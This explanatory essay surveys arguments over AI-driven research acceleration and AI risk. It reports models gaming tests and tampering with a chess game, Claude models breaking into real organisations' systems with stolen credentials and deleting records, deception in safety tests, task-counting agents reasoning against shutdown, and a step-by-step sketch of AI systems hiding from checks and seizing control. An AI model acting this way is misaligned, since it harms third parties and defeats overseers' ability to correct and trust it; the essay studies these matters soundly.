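The most direct evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying the scores of unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

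The doubling is uncertain. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The measure is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores on many tests, and like other scales of AI ability it has no fixed unit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the unreleased models make this reading untenable. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

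Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. A model's ability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows at its old pace, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If methods had supplied half of the earlier progress, for example, they would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

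Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that the gain requires ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If these figures are right, AI is already doing an enormous amount of research work, but other limits cancel out most of the gain. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

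Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has crossed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

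### Forecasts of an explosion

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to revise its expectations sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

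They reached similar dates by several methods. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, while extending the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model gives the earliest date, February 2027, when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. In a typical one of these runs, AI's research judgement matches a median researcher's by September 2026. That is generous, given that METR rated recent models as borderline at best at designing useful tests. The agreement between methods is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over a short period.

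The group's forecasting record is another reason for caution. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive of those forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up the group now infers from METR's report. The group is right to update on surprising evidence, but its forecasts have changed so much in three months that they could easily change back.

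More conventional forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used the fourth survey of its expert panel to ask about AI improving AI. According to its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, and solving programming problems is only one part of research, but the median forecast was still about five years too late.

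### Chips and slow experiments

To find a better training method, an AI researcher has to test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. The simple model leaves out this major constraint.

Suppose, as Cotra does, that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Doubling the quality of the AI researchers speeds up research by only √2, or about 1.4. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so the loop speeds up only if *r* is above 2. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the one before, whereas in the simple model it took 21% less time. Two people who agree about how fast ideas get harder to find could still disagree about whether there will be an explosion, because one thinks experiments matter more.

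Believers reply that computing power is not fixed, and that as long as it keeps growing, progress could continue even where the loop alone would fade out. They add that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, and that a better researcher wastes fewer experiments. These replies weaken the objection, but nobody outside the companies has the numbers needed to tell by how much.

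The square-root rule may be too optimistic, since it assumes that extra labour always helps at least a little. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. In a discussion of a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one commenter describes a similar limit. The commenter's team can now test more product ideas, but finds good ones about as often as before. Similarly, if each new generation of AI needs a final training run of three months, there can be at most four generations a year, however clever the researchers are.

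METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is the best evidence available against the objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The loop could also still stall in the second year, even if nothing slows it in the first.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not justified. Many things grow explosively for a time and then level off. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to the accelerating growth of the time, predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Defenders of an explosion therefore have to show that growth will stay fast while AI improves by several orders of magnitude, which is much harder than showing that it is fast now.

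Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis does not meet this standard. He points out that Turing was able to design a computer, while someone of average design ability would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Both points seem right. The thesis might still be true, but Chalmers's example gives little reason to believe it.

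Thorstad also argues that research gets steadily harder in nearly every field. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, whoever looks for them. This makes an endless explosion implausible, but as the figures for chips indicate, it does not settle whether *r* is above or below 1 for the next ten doublings.

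Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess and weather prediction. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

The two sides are often arguing about different claims. Thorstad argues against the prospect of AI that exceeds humans by orders of magnitude, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *Rebooting the Singularity*, which defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, requires only a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Superintelligence in the usual sense lies somewhere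 between the two. Thorstad's case is strong against machines as far above people as people are above mice, but much weaker against machines that are merely better than every expert at nearly everything.

### Newport's objection

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. In Newport's view, many key innovations are still missing, and larger language models will not supply them. Newport thinks AI companies get around this problem by claiming that their models will work out the rest themselves. Newport traces this idea back to Good and calls it "a rhetorical crutch" for avoiding the technical details.

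Not knowing how to build something is less of an obstacle in machine learning than in most engineering. Nobody knew how to write a program that could prove hard theorems, but developers set up a training process that rewarded correct proofs, and it produced models that could write them. This was possible only because a computer can check a proof. No one has an equally good way to score political judgement or long-term planning, so Newport's objection is serious for abilities like these.

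The charge that self-improvement is only a rhetorical device now looks weaker. Newport published the essay in September 2026, and two months later METR reported a measured speed-up and attributed most of it to AI. So far, though, AI has sped up only the improvement of existing kinds of system. If superintelligence needs a very different kind of idea, automated researchers would have to find it without knowing what to look for, just as people do now. They might find it sooner because they can try more things. Newport's essay does not name the missing innovations, so it is hard to say what result would show that AI had found one.

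## Would such systems act on their own and against their makers' wishes?

The third claim predicts both that capable AI will act independently and that it will pursue aims its makers did not intend. The first prediction is much easier to defend, because an AI system becomes independent whenever people stop checking its steps, which they have strong reasons to do.

### Why people hand over longer tasks

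Supervision takes time. Suppose an agent needs twenty minutes and 200 steps to do a programmer's day of work. If a person spends a minute approving each step, the job takes three hours and forty minutes, and the person is busy for nearly all of it. If the person only checks the finished program, which takes half an hour, the job takes fifty minutes. A firm that insists on approving every step loses much of the time the agent could save, and a competitor that doesn't can charge less.

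States often care more about speed than cost. For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically track and shoot down incoming missiles, because the crew might not have time to decide. A government that expects AI to attack its computer networks has the same reason to let AI defend them without waiting for human approval.

AI companies have already handed a good deal of their own work to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers this ordinary business.

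A machine does not have to desire independence to act against its makers' wishes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of doubters, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks the worry confuses recent advances in one aspect of AI with the far harder job of building "sentient volitional intelligence". But nobody thinks a chess program desires victory, and it will still sacrifice its queen to win.

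People can also take back the independence they give agents. A company whose agent deletes a customer database will probably supervise the next one more closely. But supervision tends to loosen as a system proves reliable, so a rare serious mistake is likely to happen when nobody is watching. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 17.2% of them as destructive actions and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so they cannot be used to calculate an accident rate. But they do suggest that people already let agents take irreversible actions.

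### Rewarding a stand-in

Training rewards a score that is only a stand-in for what developers want. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

A simplified model of reinforcement learning illustrates how cheating can spread without anyone intending it. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the tests 60% of the time, while a cheat that exploits a flaw in the tests passes 95% of the time. At first the model cheats in 1% of attempts. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each strategy by its average score, and then rescales the two so that they add up to 100%. After *n* rounds, the odds of cheating are

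odds = (1/99) × (0.95/0.60)^n

After ten rounds the model cheats in half its attempts, and after twenty in 99%.

Developers can reverse this by catching cheats and giving them a score of zero. If they catch more than about 37% of cheats, the average cheat scores less than 60% and honest work scores higher. But this assumes that every kind of cheat is equally easy to catch. If the checks always miss one kind, that kind still scores 95% and continues to spread.

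Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat fairly. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36% of its 123 runs. Because the models had no honest way to win, the result is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one. But it shows that a model can pursue its literal objective by means that its users would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

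The failure of the agent that ignored a moved coin had a different cause. In its training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the coin's usual spot" always earned the same score, so no amount of further training on those levels could have distinguished between the two goals. For an advanced system, the two goals might be "do what the developers want" and "do what the developers will approve of". Both lead to the same behavior as long as developers can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as the work goes beyond what they understand.

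### Whether high ability brings good aims

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against relying on a machine's intelligence to ensure that it understands what people meant and does it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, then knowing how to reach a goal does not settle which goal to have, just as a brilliant chemist can use the same skill to make medicines or poisons.

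The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a given system is to have bad aims. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful, so their aims are not a random draw from all conceivable aims.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the usual case for existential risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The premise that AI will outgrow human control requires general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and reject them. The premise that any goal can go with any level of intelligence requires the narrower meaning of skill at reaching a fixed goal. The argument is therefore invalid if the meaning changes between the premises, and at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

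Believers can answer that the narrower meaning of intelligence is enough for both. A system far better than people at planning, programming and persuasion could outmanoeuvre them even if it never asked whether its goal was worth pursuing. Reflection might not help, because the system would have to judge its goal by some standard, which could also be wrong. Müller and Cannon do show that believers can't describe an AI as more intelligent than people and then assume it will have whichever abilities the argument needs. But they accept that AI with only the narrower kind of intelligence could do very significant damage.

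Current models provide some evidence that knowing what is right does not guarantee doing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simulated business in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

### Why different goals could lead to the same sub-goals

Misaligned aims are much more dangerous in a system that resists correction. The argument that a system might resist, called instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom's 2012 list of such sub-goals also includes keeping one's present goals and improving one's abilities.

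Suppose an agent completes one task a day for 100 days, and its aim counts completed tasks and nothing else. There is a 30% chance that someone will stop it for good at day 50. If it accepts that risk, its expected total is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 tasks

If an AI agent with 100 tasks can give up one to avoid being stopped early, it will complete 99. If being stopped would leave it with fewer, an agent that picks the plan with the higher total will prevent the stop. This choice doesn't depend on a fear of death, or on whether the tasks are curing diseases or sorting invoices.

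Changing any one of several assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Each row below shows the original example with one change.

| Change | Expected total if it accepts the stop | Expected total if it tries to prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 99 |
| Another agent would finish the tasks, and the aim counts those too | 100 | 99 |
| Interfering costs it the equivalent of 20 tasks | 85 | 79 |
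| It counts only tasks up to day 53 | 52.1 | 52 |
| One attempt in five fails, and people then stop it before it completes anything | 85 | 79.2 |
| People would stop it only if its tasks had become harmful, and each harmful task counts as −1 | 85 | 69 |

The last row is a simple version of an idea from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An agent has a reason to let people stop it if it is unsure what they want and treats their decision to stop it as evidence of what they want. But it must also be unsure whether its tasks are useful. If it is certain that they are, the first row applies.

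The example also assumes that the agent plans, knows it might be stopped and has some way to prevent that. These were once large assumptions about AI. Agents that work through week-long projects clearly plan to some degree, but that doesn't mean they keep the same aim from one project to the next.

### Intelligence without a will to dominate

LeCun rejects the idea that intelligent machines would want to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans have both. Evolution gave humans and other social animals that drive because it helped them survive and reproduce, they say, but engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), adding that being smart is not the same as wanting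 something.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that AI will be ambitious because clever people often are. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, because the agent that counts tasks has no drive to dominate either. Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the reply with the example of a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

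LeCun's better objection was that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards. The table includes one such safeguard, in the row where the agent loses 20 tasks if it interferes. Engineers would add such penalties, test them on weak systems first and improve them gradually, as they did with jet engines.

However, developers would have to train the penalty in, and training relies on stand-ins for what they want. The instruction "do not interfere with people's decisions" is easy to write, but it is hard to score every action against it. If developers penalize the interference they notice, the agent may learn to avoid all interference, or only the kinds they notice. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is fair as long as failures are visible and engineers survive to learn from them, which has been true of AI so far.

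Pinker also argued in 2018 that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a really intelligent machine would not take a request so literally that it caused a disaster. He was right about understanding, since today's models usually grasp what a user intends. But a model can understand an intention without acting on it, as the price-fixing example suggests.

Pinker (2026) returns to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a November essay attacking *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers think they have solved alignment, ends poverty and most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone because people are in its way. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because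 he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth. The essay's subtitle distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom".

The distinction is useful because a person can think that AI needs careful engineering without expecting it to exterminate humanity. The scenario also requires much more than the third claim does. Its AI must have an aim that extends over years, hide that aim the whole time and succeed. Even if this is implausible, an AI could still be misaligned in less dramatic ways. But the AI in the scenario kills people because they are an obstacle to its plans, so arguing that AI would have no will to dominate does not answer the scenario. A doubter has to explain why an advanced AI would not have such far-reaching plans.

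### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple illustration, an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads only to shutdown, while the right path lets the agent choose any of three other outcomes. If the four outcomes are given random values, without favouring any of them, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies to the right three times in four. With 99 outcomes on the right, the probability rises to 99 in 100.

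Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries. They define "power" as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with fewer options, so for most possible goals the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that these theorems fall well short of supporting the warning about AI. Keeping options open is very different from disempowering humanity, and a delivery robot does it harmlessly when it recharges before its battery runs out. The theorems also describe ideal behaviour under most conceivable goals, whereas a real system has whatever goals its training produced. Training doesn't choose goals at random, so what is true of most conceivable goals may not be true of a real system's goals.

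The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. Gallow found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to favour choices that give it more options later. Gallow did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

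Thorstad and Gallow seem right that the theorems add little to the case for catastrophe. But developers don't choose goals at random, and that can also count against Thorstad and Gallow. Customers want agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles, and an agent with such a goal has more reason to stay in operation and keep its tools than one with random desires. The argument that AI systems would resist their makers therefore depends less on mathematics than on how precisely developers can shape what a system learns, and whether they make it accept correction as reliably as they make it finish tasks.

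### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published measurements of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports more of the rates in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

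| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating doesn't rise automatically with ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheats least. In Palisade's chess games, though, the newer o3 cheated far more than o1-preview. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The most natural explanation is that training makes a large difference, which supports the view that developers will solve such problems as they arise.

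Even at a rate of 0.8%, a million similar runs would include about 8,000 with cheating. The tests also measure cheating only on ordinary tasks, so they can't show how a future system would behave if it had much more to gain.

The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from the view that small cheats are a warning about settings where more is at stake. Some evidence supports this view. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour.

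How often agents cheat also depends heavily on their surroundings. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. The instruction comes close to inviting cheating, so the 33% is weak evidence about normal use. The effect of a teammate's example is more worrying, because agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more in teams.

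Cheating makes other evidence less reliable too. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its tests of ability, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. All five models it checked on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. NIST, the US standards body, says the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

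### Four break-ins by Claude models

The most serious evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model was given a fictional target and asked to retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did because the test environment was misconfigured. The exercises involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

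The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

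In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

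These incidents support part of the argument for instrumental convergence. Nobody gave Mythos 5 the goal of acquiring other people's credentials, but it acquired them as a means to an ordinary goal. However, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination with other agents or attempts to evade oversight. Some of the models' behaviour even counts against the argument. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had tried and failed to abort its task. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, though it usually carried on in Anthropic's reruns. Harming strangers to finish an exercise is dangerous, but it is different from resisting shutdown.

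The circumstances were also unusual, because the exercises instructed the models to attack something and Anthropic had removed the safeguards its public models have. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, although a first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for possible signs of internet access. Anthropic made this assessment itself, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

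When Anthropic recreated the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The drop suggests that better training helps, but how much is unclear because nobody knows what the newer models would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release checks had failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

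The finding that the models hid nothing applies only to these four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that AISI also found deception in its tests.

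### Why METR considers present risk low

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Its *Risk Report* (2026) reaches this rating through a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour.

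In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with the rating but largely not with the reasons for it. They judge the risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They consider Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

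This is real evidence against an imminent disaster from models of July 2026. It is much weaker evidence about their successors, because abilities change faster than the other factors. Abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR did think the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

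In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no deliberate weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Breaking into a network on instruction is not misalignment, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. But limited ability stops protecting people once systems become more capable. With the same aims, the agent that counts tasks accepts the stop if attempts to prevent it would fail one time in five, but tries to prevent it if they would fail only one time in ten.

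## How this could become a catastrophe, and how probable it is

An agent that stops people from switching it off is a serious problem for its owner, but a catastrophe for humanity would be far worse. The fourth claim is that AI could cause one, and believers describe three main routes: AI systems could seize control, people could gradually hand control over, or people could use AI to kill on an enormous scale. These depend on different parts of the argument, so a good objection to one may not affect the others.

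| Route | Needs human-level AI? | Needs AI far beyond human level? | Needs AI to act independently? | Needs unintended aims? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems seize control | In fields that bring power | No, but it makes success likelier | Yes | Yes |
| People gradually lose influence | Yes, in most kinds of work | No | Yes | No |
| People use AI for mass harm | Only in the relevant field | No | No | No |

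### AI systems seize control

Carlsmith describes what AI systems would need in order to take power from people who were trying to stop them. Suppose thousands of copies of an agent manage computer networks for companies around the world and share an aim people would not tolerate if they knew about it. The copies first have to avoid notice by behaving well wherever someone is checking. They then need computing power to run more copies, which they can get by hacking or by renting it with money they have earned or stolen. They can also use money to hire people, who need not know who employs them. With enough money and labour, they can influence politics, gain control of automated factories and weapons, or develop new technology. Eventually nobody can stop them, and humans have lost control whether or not anyone has died.

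Every step could fail. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Research needs laboratories and experiments, no matter how clever the researcher is. A system that is better at hacking than any person may still lose to a large security team with good AI of its own.

Early failures would also alert people. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to cause smaller disasters first, leading to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. But such correction takes time, and rapid progress would leave less of it. If safer systems are more expensive or less capable, careful developers will lose ground to careless ones. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years because it does not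 yet expect misbehavior to succeed.

Killing everyone would be a further step. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament argued about this, according to a summary by Rose Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might spread engineered diseases or use up resources that people need to survive. The doubters' point makes extinction less likely than a loss of control, without reducing the probability of a loss of control itself.

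### People gradually lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which no AI system tries to take over. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to employ people and sell what people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Voting and boycotts matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence matters more and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

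If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, firms and governments will no longer depend on people. Nobody has to plan this, because the competition that leads them to stop checking an AI agent's work would also lead them to replace people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, just as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. An automated army might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse to do.

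People could lose influence while getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 10%, their total income would still rise by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this combination relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy so far that people could not afford necessities, even in a booming economy.

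The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this only moves the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The difficulty is real, but pensioners also depend on governments and keep considerable political power by voting. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers.

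Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. In them, each harm worsens the others and meets no resistance, whereas people who expect to lose their jobs or influence usually organise. Jedlička expects people to react before the most advanced AI arrives, so the future could branch or reverse in ways the scenarios ignore.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers resistance, but mostly to explain how it might fail. Resistance would have to succeed in most of the powerful countries, because a country that restricted AI alone might fall behind the others. It would also have to come while people could still threaten to strike. They may be able to do so for longer than the scenario suggests, because AI that matched people only at non-physical work would still leave employers dependent on nurses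 and electricians.

### People use AI for mass harm

Someone could misuse an AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI isn't misaligned, because it would be doing what its user asks. Making AI more obedient would only make this easier.

The usual example is a biological weapon. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could help create one. It could design diseases that are deadlier or spread more easily than natural ones, and explain to untrained people how to make them. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers used a drug-design AI to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known.

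The risk of a disastrous attack depends heavily on how many people could carry one out. Suppose that each person with the necessary knowledge has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to cause a disaster. With 1,000 such people, the chance of a disaster is about 0.1% a year. With a million, it is about 63%. This assumes that the additional people are as likely to attack and succeed as the first 1,000, which is probably too pessimistic, since someone who knows how to make a weapon may still lack the materials or the laboratory skill.

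Accidents do not require superintelligence either. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards and colleagues give the example of a government that connects AI to its nuclear weapons. They think a flawed, unintelligent system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one. A nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill a tenth of humanity, but is much less likely to kill everyone.

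### Whether people would stop it in time

Richards and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible. They still think it would be extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity, because it would first have to pass several checkpoints at which people could intervene.

Richards and colleagues begin with how one species drives another extinct, which it can do by competing for resources, hunting the other species or changing its environment. This doesn't require superior intelligence. Plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, hundreds of millions of years ago, by changing the atmosphere. AI does not compete with people for resources at present, because people supply it with electricity and chips. Before it could do without them, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, which would take a long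 time and be visible to everyone. An AI that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, but a government would first have to build such weapons and put AI in charge of them. Richards and colleagues argue that as long as a superintelligence depended on people, it would want to preserve humanity, because it would need people just as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

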